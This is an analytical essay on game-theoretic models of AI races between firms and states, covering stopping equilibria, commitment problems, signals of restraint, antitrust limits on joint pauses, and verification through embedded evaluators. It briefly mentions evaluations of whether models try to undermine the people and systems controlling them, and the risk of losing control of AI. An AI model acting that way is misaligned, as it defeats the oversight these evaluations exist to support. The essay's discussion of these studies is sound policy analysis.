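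A firm can try to end the race by stopping first and hoping that its rival follows. Compared with racing forever, the firm gains about 21 if the rival is rational and loses about 4 if it isn't. Stopping first is worth the risk if the chance that the rival is rational is above about 17%.

Both firms could also stop on an agreed date. Each is then tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Waiting lowers the firm's payoff by about 45 if the rival is rational, because the danger continues until the confirmation arrives, and raises it by about 4 if the rival never stops. So stopping on the agreed date is better if trust is above about 9%.

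Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it harder to agree on a date to stop, because each firm loses little by waiting to confirm that the other has stopped. If the average lag is half a year instead of two years, the trust needed to stop first falls to 8%, while the trust needed to stop on an agreed date rises to 18%.

Trust falls into up to three regions. When trust is low, rational firms race forever in every equilibrium. In the middle region, they can either all stop immediately or all race forever in equilibrium. When trust is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would do better to stop first. The table gives the boundaries for the example, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. When the lag is a year or less, there is no middle region. The last column is for a firm that thinks there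 is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational.

| Average lag | Low trust is below | High trust is above | What can happen when trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% | Both stop now, or both race forever |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% | Both race forever |
| 1 year | 11% | 11% | Both race forever |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% | Some chance of stopping in every equilibrium |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% | Some chance of stopping in every equilibrium |

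At this level of trust, cutting the lag from four years to two destroys the equilibrium in which both firms stop, while cutting it to six months makes stopping first worthwhile. Faster detection can therefore hurt before it helps, but in this example it can hurt only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. If the hazard and both profit rates are ten times smaller, the range is about 31% to 48%, which seems a more plausible level of trust between real competitors. Even then, faster detection can destroy that equilibrium only while the lag is longer than about five years, though the firms may race forever if the lag stays above about a year and a half.

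Clark, in *Import AI 468*, an issue of his AI newsletter, reads the paper as support for "trust, but verify". He wants companies to share information about their AI development, with tools to verify it, and compares this to nuclear arms control. The calculations above mostly support him if AI developers could detect each other's stops within months, but less so if better verification still left rivals waiting for years. Even immediate detection is not enough when trust is very low. In the example, firms whose trust is below 4.7% would still race forever.

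High trust doesn't guarantee that the race will stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in this region, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most

(ℓ\*/ℓ)<sup>2</sup>,

where ℓ is the odds that a rival is rational and ℓ\* is the odds at which stopping first becomes worthwhile. Suppose the lag is two years, so that ℓ\* is 0.21, and trust starts at 23%, which is odds of 0.3. As time passes without a stop, each firm becomes less confident that its rival is rational. Once the odds have fallen from 0.3 to 0.21, stopping first is no longer worth the risk. A rational firm might therefore hold out forever with a probability of 0.21/0.3, or 70%, and both might do so with a probability of 49%. At 50% trust, the limit would be only about 4%.

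Even this applies only if both firms are rational. If one is the type that never stops, disaster is certain in this example, whatever the other does. If each firm correctly believes the other has a 20% chance of being rational, both are rational only 4% of the time. With a two-year lag, such firms are in the high-trust region, where a rational firm is willing to stop, but at least 96% of their races still end in disaster.

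More competitors would probably make this worse. If firms detect a stop instantly and don't doubt each other's rationality, Fudenberg and Koh can extend the argument for the ceiling to any number of firms, because each stop prompts the next. But a single firm that never stops is enough to keep the danger going. A company that gave each of five competitors an independent 80% chance of being willing to stop would have only a 33% chance of facing five willing competitors.

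### Whether a shared danger restrains anyone

Tan (2025) presents an opposing model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that a greater danger doesn't restrain the rivals. Each decides when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so safely gets nearly everything. A catastrophe would destroy both rivals, whichever deployed first, so the harm cancels out when a rival compares deploying with waiting. Rivals then deploy even when they expect the result to do them more harm than good, and the range of conditions in which they do so widens as the catastrophe gets more severe. Tan concludes that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't slow the race.

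The two models differ mainly in what happens after one side holds back. Tan studies a race that is already under way and assumes by default that the rival will accelerate, so waiting doesn't prevent the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the technology has passed the ceiling, a rational rival that sees a firm stop will stop too, so the firm can prevent the disaster by stopping. If trust is zero, however, their model gives nearly the same result as Tan's, because a firm that is certain its rival will never stop does better to race, however high the hazard.

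The greater the danger, the less trust the firms need to rule out endless racing. In the constant-hazard example with a two-year lag, endless racing stops being an equilibrium when trust is above 38% if the hazard is 0.6 a year, 17% if it is 1, and 7% if it is 2. A warning shot could therefore end a race between firms that trust each other a little, but not between firms that have no trust in each other. It could also backfire if a firm kept racing after the incident, because its rivals might conclude that it would never stop.

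Anthropic's argument in June against pausing alone is close to Tan's view of a race, but the joint, verified pause it preferred fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes that proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. In the model, it amounts to an agreed stopping date with confirmation, and each firm would be tempted to wait for confirmation that its rival had stopped before stopping itself.

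### How this differs from bargaining during war

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as a rival AI firm keeps racing, the other firm becomes more convinced that its rival will never stop. Armies in Powell's model of war also learn from delay, but they become more convinced that a surviving enemy is strong. The AI firms have no hidden strength to discover, because both advance at the same speed and have the same profits and costs. Their race also includes nothing like a battle that one firm might win by luck.

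This learning also has the opposite effect from learning in Powell's model, where a side that discovers its enemy is strong makes a better offer, which brings peace closer. In the AI model, a firm that loses confidence in its rival becomes less willing to stop first, and if it waits too long it will never stop. An AI race that lasted for years could therefore convince each developer that restraint was pointless, even if both had been willing to stop at the beginning.

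Under Slantchev's principle of convergence, armies settle when they roughly agree on how the war would go. The principle doesn't apply here either. Two firms could agree on the danger, the profits, who is ahead and the exact chance that each of them is rational, and still race forever because that chance is too low.

Some models of war are closer to this one. In Langlois and Langlois's model, for example, each side holds to an extreme position and waits for the other to give in. But those rivals can make serious offers and choose not to, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can only race or stop. A firm can't ask for a share of its rival's profits, propose a date or promise to stop if the other does.

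A firm in the AI model also has less to fear from giving in. In Fearon's model of war, a side that accepts modest terms reveals that it is weak, and its enemy then demands more. In the AI model, a firm that stops past the ceiling loses customers only until its rival notices, because a rational rival then stops too. The model doesn't include any further demands the rival could make. Leaving out later demands may make stopping look easier than it would be for real companies, which would go on competing and negotiating afterward.

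### What offers and payments might change

Fudenberg and Koh don't study negotiation, so most of what follows is inference from their model.

The simplest addition to the model would be to let the firms talk. In the middle region of trust, both firms stopping and both racing are equilibria, and rational firms would much prefer the one in which both stop. A public proposal to stop on a particular date might be enough to make each expect the other to stop. But accepting the proposal wouldn't show that a firm meant to stop, because a firm that never meant to would gain if its rival did, and so would accept as readily as a rational firm. Talk could help two firms choose a date if they already trusted each other enough to keep to one.

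A payment could reduce the advantage of stopping second. With a lag of half a year, the first firm to stop gets about 63 and the second about 81. If the second paid the first 9, both would get 72, and neither would have a reason to wait for the other. A smaller payment would be enough if detection were faster, since the difference is only about 1.4 when the average lag is a week. However, the first firm would receive nothing from a rival that never stopped, so the payment wouldn't protect it against the risk that matters most when trust is low. Each firm might also delay stopping to hold out for a bigger payment.

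Sharing the market could do more, because it would work before the race reached the ceiling. If each firm in the main example always had half the market, neither could use better technology to take customers from the other. The ceiling would fall from 3.5 years to 1.0, which is also the best time for both to stop, and the chance of disaster would fall from 78% to 22%. The firms would not have to agree to limit development, since each would want to stop then anyway. But something would have to hold them to the agreement to share the market, which competition law would normally forbid.

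Two of the other models also suggest that sharing the prize would help. Tan finds that rivals no longer deploy too early if the winner has to share enough of what it gains. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, removing the contest to be fastest reduces the probability of catastrophe more than making developers take into account the danger they create for each other. The probability is 12% if developers gain nothing from being faster than their rivals but still ignore most of that danger, and 33% if they take all of it into account but still compete to be fastest.

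States might compensate each other with technology instead of money. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the lagging side agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader stops sharing, the lagging side can start racing again, and the shared discoveries help keep that threat credible. The pact can therefore work even when nobody would believe a promise of money. When the rewards for leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. It also depends on the lagging side's right to start again, which firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model give up when they stop.

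## The view that unenforceable promises block agreement

Two rivals might learn everything they wanted to know about each other and still fail to settle. In most models of war, a side that accepts an offer gets what it was promised. But the winner of an AI race may become so strong that nobody can make it keep its promises, and a rival who expects this has no reason to accept them. Better information doesn't solve this problem, and could even make things worse by showing one side how soon the other will be too strong to hold to its promises.

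### What a promised share is worth

Suppose a leader, L, is about to gain a decisive advantage over a follower, F. The prize is worth 100, and L promises F half of it. Once L has its advantage, it can keep the promise and have 50, or take everything and have 90, after losing 10 in trade and reputation for breaking its word. F can foresee that L would take everything. If F attacks or sabotages L's project now, while it still can, each side ends up with 30. F therefore attacks, although both would have preferred the equal split.

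Neither side in this example is mistaken about anything. L could promise less, but it would later hand over at most 10, because it would lose less by breaking its word than by giving up more. F wants at least 30. They can agree only if L would lose at least 30 by breaking its promise, and an equal split requires a penalty of 50. L could also pay F in advance, but F could take the money and attack anyway.

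The preventive wars Fearon describes have a similar cause. In his model, though, the declining side can still fight later, so its rival has a reason to leave it something. A rival with a decisive advantage would not have that reason, because the other side could no longer fight back effectively.

### From a decisive advantage to an early attack

*The Manhattan Trap* applies this reasoning to the United States and China. It assumes for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, since states would otherwise have much less reason to race. To provide that advantage, the technology would have to increase military power very suddenly and prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. The paper also assumes that states value their own survival above all.

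A state that sees its rival approaching superintelligence expects to lose its own nuclear deterrent, after which it will be too late to act. Before that happens, it can attack the rival's data centers and chip factories with cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stays limited.

The leader has no easy solution. A project of this size would be hard to hide. If foreign spies can steal the results, the follower will keep up, and if they can't, the follower has more reason to attack. The follower might not attack if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Promises won't help either, because no realistic penalty for breaking them could outweigh a state's survival.

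The same fear can persuade a state to build something it considers dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it would consider just as disastrous whatever happened next, so it decides to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

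Even so, *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the two states can agree not to build superintelligence at all. In its illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. The paper therefore argues that an agreement could work with far from perfect verification, and that the danger of a race might be enough to enforce it. This result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

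A promise not to seek a decisive advantage is easier to believe than a promise to share the benefits of having one. The winner would have to keep its promise to share when it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A state can also break a promise not to seek the advantage, but its rival can still respond if it finds out in time.

### Which signals of restraint could work

A leader that would leave its rivals alone has good reason to prove it. *Demonstrating Restraint* studies how it could do so in four games, which differ only in what the leader gives up by sending a signal. The leader is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing by dominating the follower, or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends its signal, and the follower then decides whether to attack. If the follower doesn't attack, the leader gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

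The numbers from the earlier example fit these games. Peace is worth 50 to each side, and an early attack leaves each with 30. An aggressive leader that uses its advantage gets 100, and the follower gets nothing. Without a signal, the follower will attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 40%. The table shows how each kind of signal can affect that decision.

| Signal | Possible example | When the leader pays | Can it prevent an attack? |
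|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that voters and allies would punish it for breaking | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Money already spent on making AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | Continued spending on the same work | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | A deposit held by a third party | Now, but it gets the deposit back if it keeps its promise | Yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

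Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive leader has more to gain by looking harmless. It expects 100 if the follower leaves it alone and 30 if the follower attacks, so it would sacrifice as much as 70 to prevent an attack, while a restrained leader would sacrifice at most 20. Any sacrifice too large for the aggressive leader would therefore also be too large for the restrained one. Mobilizing an army works as a signal of resolve because a bluffing state is less willing to do it, but the state with the worst intentions may be willing to sacrifice the most to look peaceful.

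A large enough penalty or deposit works without revealing which kind of leader the follower faces. Both kinds make the promise and keep it, because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it.

The paper finds one case in which a signal lets the follower tell the two types of leader apart. An aggressive leader may be afraid to leave its advantage unused, because the follower could catch up. If that fear lowers its payoff by at least 20, and the penalty for breaking a promise is at least 70, it would rather be attacked than make the promise. The follower can then identify the aggressive leader, but still attacks it.

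A penalty of 50 has no obvious source. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. A deposit doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish, but it has to be very large, because a sum that seems huge today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

The paper's most practical suggestion is that the United States deposit many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay there indefinitely, whereas if the deposit were money due back on a fixed date, a government could wait until it was returned and then break the promise. The United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to strike both the host and its adversary at the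 same time.

If a change of government might make a restrained leader aggressive before it gains its advantage, the follower will hold off only if it thinks the chance of that is below 40%. *Demonstrating Restraint* says this can undermine even promises backed by a penalty. That seems too pessimistic when the penalty is large enough to deter an aggressive leader, since it would also deter a restrained one that became aggressive. The change would matter if the new government wanted dominance enough to accept the penalty.

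Weaker measures include appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more say over a first strike. Such a law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack using AI weapons might meet neither condition. Some measures could also alarm other countries by leading them to expect new weapons.

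Measures like these could still be enough if the follower is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one, or whether the leader would use it to dominate others. If the follower considers each of these 70% likely, given the ones before, it puts the chance of being dominated at 34% and does better to wait. It would tolerate more risk if war were worse. If an early attack left each side with 10 instead of 30, the follower would wait unless it thought the chance of being dominated was above 80%.

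### Whether the winner could take everything

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) An AI system might easily overpower rivals fifteen steps behind but not rivals one step behind. Getting that far ahead may be hard, because followers can copy or steal the leader's models and sabotage its data centers. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull away but lose control of its own systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

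This weakens the commitment argument, since a winner that still depended on other countries would have a reason to keep its word. But theft and sabotage are less reassuring than the other reasons a decisive advantage might not emerge, because rivals that avoid domination this way are already fighting a limited version of the conflict that an agreement was supposed to prevent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their case with payoff tables. In the first, each side gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races, so each does better to race whatever the other does. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. Racing and holding back are now equally good if the other side holds back, but racing is still better if the other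 side races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. If racing alone were worth only 2, a state would do better to hold back if it was more than 50% confident that its rival would too.

They say readers shouldn't rely much on the exact numbers, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Their main reply is that no rival is certain to race, and that one state's restraint makes the other's more likely. That may be true, but a deal still depends on trust.

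### Trading technology for restraint

Under the technology-sharing pact in Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the follower can race again if the leader stops sharing. In their model, discoveries come by chance, and any discovery may be the final breakthrough. Only the leader does research under the pact. Each time it discovers something, it gives the follower an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same.

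Money often wouldn't work as well. A leader that paid the follower to stay out would keep pulling ahead until the follower was too far behind to threaten a race. The leader would then stop paying. The follower would foresee this and leave the deal just before that point. The leader would foresee that and stop paying a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. This happens when discoveries come quickly, because the follower can then predict when the payments will end.

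In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower that is one behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader will probably win anyway and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Higher stakes can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing the race to a quarter, the pact fails at every gap because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

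Real rivals may find it hard to tell how large the gap between them is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes between how long ago the leader was where the follower is now and how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. The second period can be shorter because followers can learn from what the leader has already done. A follower six months behind that covered the same ground twice as fast would catch up three months after the leader stopped.

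Under the pact, the leader keeps the last discovery for itself, and the follower suffers whatever losing the race involves. The follower accepts this partly because it benefits from shared technology until then, which takes about 25 rounds on average in the example above. The model gives the follower no way to attack. If it could, a follower that expected its rival to dominate it in the end might still prefer to attack first, so the pact may only postpone the commitment problem.

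Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that could have built their own within a decade. The final version of 1968 also promised these countries help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could develop them.

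The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is encouraging but imperfect evidence. Some studies find that countries that receive help with civilian nuclear programs are more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that signing the treaty makes countries less likely to start a weapons program. Security guarantees from allies also persuaded some countries not to build weapons. The leading states already had the bomb when the treaty was negotiated, so the other countries knew what they were giving up, whereas a country that gave up on superintelligence would be giving up something nobody had yet seen.

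### Small steps that either side can reverse

Rivals who can't trust each other to keep a large promise may be able to keep a series of small ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that the threat of racing again can give firms a reason to slow down now. In its main model, firms may settle into either racing or pacing when the hazard is moderate, but only pacing can last when the hazard is high.

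Suppose each round of mutual restraint is worth 3 more to each side than a round of racing, and each side values the next round at 90% of this one. Restraint in all future rounds is then worth 27 more than racing. A side that could gain 50 by breaking a single large agreement would break it. If the sides divide the agreement into five steps, and cheating on any one step gains only 10, each side does better to keep its word, because cheating would end cooperation worth 27.

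This works only while the victim can respond. Suppose cheating also has some chance of giving the cheater a decisive advantage worth another 50. Cheating is then the better choice if that chance is above 34%. So each step has to shift little power as well as take little time. A one-month halt could be a small step this year but a dangerous one later, if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. And if both sides knew which step would be the last, neither would expect the other to keep its word on that step, and cooperation could unravel backward from it, as it does with payments in Stafford and Trager's model.

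### Who could sign

Courts can enforce contracts between companies, but American competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic proposed in June. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A pause would be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

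A company that paused on its own would run little legal risk, because it would not have made an agreement with anyone. A joint pause would need definite commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating to be credible. Felstead points out that these same features would prove in court that an agreement existed.

A safety justification might fail even if a court considered it. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Paying a competitor to stop would probably look even more like a cartel.

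The companies didn't have to sign anything to be sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued on September 18. They claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with it. All three endorsements came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The subscribers don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

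More definite statements would be easier for other companies to trust, but also easier for plaintiffs to use against the companies that made them. Under current law, one-off decisions by single companies are therefore safer, although Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead.

Governments could change this, for example by mediating talks between the companies, as Amodei suggested in September. Anthropic had been asking regulators for guidance on safety cooperation since at least 2025, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether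 slowing down together should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop at certain levels of capability. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring, and they would not have to trust each other, because the government would punish any that cheated. The law would largely solve the commitment problem between American companies, unless one of them became more powerful than the state.

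A law of that kind would leave foreign developers free to continue. The United States and China can sign a treaty without violating competition law, and each can make its own companies comply, but no higher authority can enforce the treaty between them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They add that enforcement would have to be very strong if cheating could bring a decisive advantage, and that there are few concrete proposals. Sanctions also work only while the country breaking the treaty still needs its trading partners.

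### Whether the prize can be divided

Rivals can divide profits, chips and access to AI models, but they can't divide dominance in the same way, because two states can't each dominate the other. They might be able to share control of a single system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposes designing AI so that several companies or governments can easily oversee it together, for example by giving it information about the beliefs and values of each. Nobody would then have to be first to have a say in how it was used. But the report adds that sharing control between companies could lead to collusion, which competition law is meant to prevent.

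*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) makes a similar case for joint ownership by two nations, and warns that they may build separate systems if they can't agree on what a shared one should do. If the shared system needed the consent of both, neither would have to rely on the other's promise to hand over a share later, because each would already hold something the other needed. This protection would last only as long as neither could copy the system or build a better one alone.

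The follower may need far less than half. Suppose, as in Forethought's example, that each side has 10 units of resources now, that the winner could have 10,000, and that both value every tenfold increase equally. The winner could leave its rival 100 units, ten times what the rival has now, and still keep 9,900. Those last 100 units would be worth only about 0.4% as much to the winner as a tenfold increase, so even a small penalty might deter it from taking them.

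However, resources may not be the winner's main concern. A rival that stays independent can keep developing AI, and a winner that fears this might take everything even though it has little use for the last 1% of resources.

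## What rivals can observe about each other's AI

After a battle, both armies know who won, and in Slantchev's model neither can fake the result. AI developers control much more of what their rivals see. Each decides when to release an AI system, which test scores to publish and what to say about its unreleased systems.

### Releases, scores, chips and leaks

The table compares a battle with the main kinds of evidence that AI rivals have about each other. The comparison is an inference, since nobody seems to have studied AI evidence this way.

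| Evidence | Who sees it? | When? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A battle | Both armies | Immediately | Neither side alone |
| A model release | Anyone who can use the model | After a period of internal use | The developer |
| A benchmark score | Everyone, once someone publishes it | Usually at or after release | The developer, and any independent testers |
| A chip count | The owner exactly, sellers and governments roughly | From construction onward | The owner, its suppliers and export officials |
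| A leak | Whoever receives it | Unpredictably | The leaker |

A release shows only the minimum a developer can do, because its best model may still be inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, even outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. Some of the worst risks may arise long before that, while the company is using the model internally. A rival can't tell whether a silent developer has nothing to show or is hiding a strong model. An army that stays in its barracks can be just as hard to judge, but it can't win a war from there, whereas a developer may be able to use an unreleased model to build a better one.

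Chips are harder to hide, because a large data center needs land, power and suppliers. But counting chips, like counting soldiers before a battle, shows a rival's resources without showing how, or how well, it uses them. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a developer with better methods can do more with fewer chips.

Inspectors would face a similar problem, which Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Outsiders can recognize a nuclear program by its distinctive facilities, but civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so checking a country's military AI could mean searching through its economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military systems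 recognizable, for instance by requiring watermarks or separate hardware. This would help a rival identify a military system but not judge how good it was.

A leak can be more believable than an announcement if the company clearly didn't want it to get out, but it may also give the rival the technology. Spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, according to the draft version of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. An AI developer who learns how a rival's model works may be able to build one like it, whereas a general who watches the enemy win a battle doesn't acquire the enemy's army. A strong developer therefore has the same difficulty proving its strength as Japan had in 1904, when it could not convince Russia without giving away its plans.

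### How little a matching score can show

A developer can also learn from a rival's stronger model without a leak, by training its own model on the rival model's answers. This is called distillation. The resulting model may score almost as well on a benchmark, even if its developer could not have built the original.

Suppose a rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong rival matches the leader's score on any given benchmark with probability 0.9. A weak one, helped by copying, does so with probability 0.8. Each match then multiplies the odds that the rival is strong by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. After three independent matches, the probability that it is strong is

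0.9<sup>3</sup>/(0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.8<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 59%.

The leader has seen its rival succeed in all three attempts but has learned very little from them. The table shows how much more the leader would learn if copying helped the rival less.

| A weak rival's chance of matching each score | Probability that the rival is strong after 1 match | After 3 matches | After 10 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
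| 30% | 75% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 80% | 53% | 59% | 76% |

These figures assume each benchmark is a separate test. If copying one model helps with all three, the second and third matches may add almost no information beyond the first.

People disagree about how much copying helps. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed American official described distillation as Washington's main explanation for how Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In the example, someone who thinks a weak rival would have only a 30% chance of matching each score becomes 96% sure the rival is strong, while someone who puts that chance at 80% becomes only 59% sure. The two could therefore see the same scores and disagree more than they did before.

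Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Suppose nobody copies, and a weak rival has only a 30% chance of matching each score. If it takes ten tests and publishes its three best results, there is a 62% chance that all three will be matches. A strong rival would almost certainly have three matches to publish. Seeing three published matches therefore raises the probability that the rival is strong from 50% to only 62%, about the same as when copying is easy. Independent testers who publish every result would prevent this, but only for the models they can use.

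An original result is more informative than a matched one. If a strong rival has a 30% chance of solving a problem that no other model has solved, and a weak one has a 3% chance, a single success raises the probability that the rival is strong to 91%. At the copying rate, it would take about 20 matches to raise it that far. A leader should therefore watch for things its rival does first, although the rival can hide its strength by keeping those successes secret.

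### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators can sometimes see AI models that rival developers can't. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial that let METR examine the most capable internal models of four competitors in the same month. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access, but no Chinese company took part.

Anthropic gave six METR evaluators employee-like access in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it won't publish some safety-related information, such as how it trains its models and how much computing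 power it uses, because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Instead, the company lets evaluators see such information and publish their conclusions.

METR's first major assessment under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Its competitors therefore learned METR's conclusion but not most of the reasons for it.

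The conclusion that progress had roughly doubled was also imprecise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and a competitor deciding whether it could catch up would want to know which end was closer to the truth. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic therefore shares some of its competitors' uncertainty about its strength, and that part of the uncertainty doesn't come from private information.

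Still, access to the company made a difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a best estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A competitor that read only the August report would have slightly underestimated Anthropic's speed, though nothing in that report was clearly false.

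OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team of six has four months inside the company to examine whether models try to undermine the people and systems controlling them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception and similar behavior. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the program is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

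Apollo negotiated the right to tell the public what limits it worked under. If an evaluator reports no problem, competitors and the public need to know whether it looked everywhere or only where the company allowed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

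Most of these assessments examine how dangerous the models are, and few examine who is ahead, so they are better suited to reducing the uncertainty that all developers share than to revealing one developer's strength to another. An evaluator could reveal more about a developer's strength by, for example, certifying only that its best internal model was above or below an agreed level. Competitors would then learn roughly where they stood without learning how to catch up, though this would not necessarily make the race safer.

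### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection on AGI and security that the main danger is a long period in which states may miscalculate because they are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is the problem, because competition already leads developers to neglect safety. Both could be right if openness prevents some mistakes but also makes competition fiercer.

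*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

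A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' "enmity" toward each other. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

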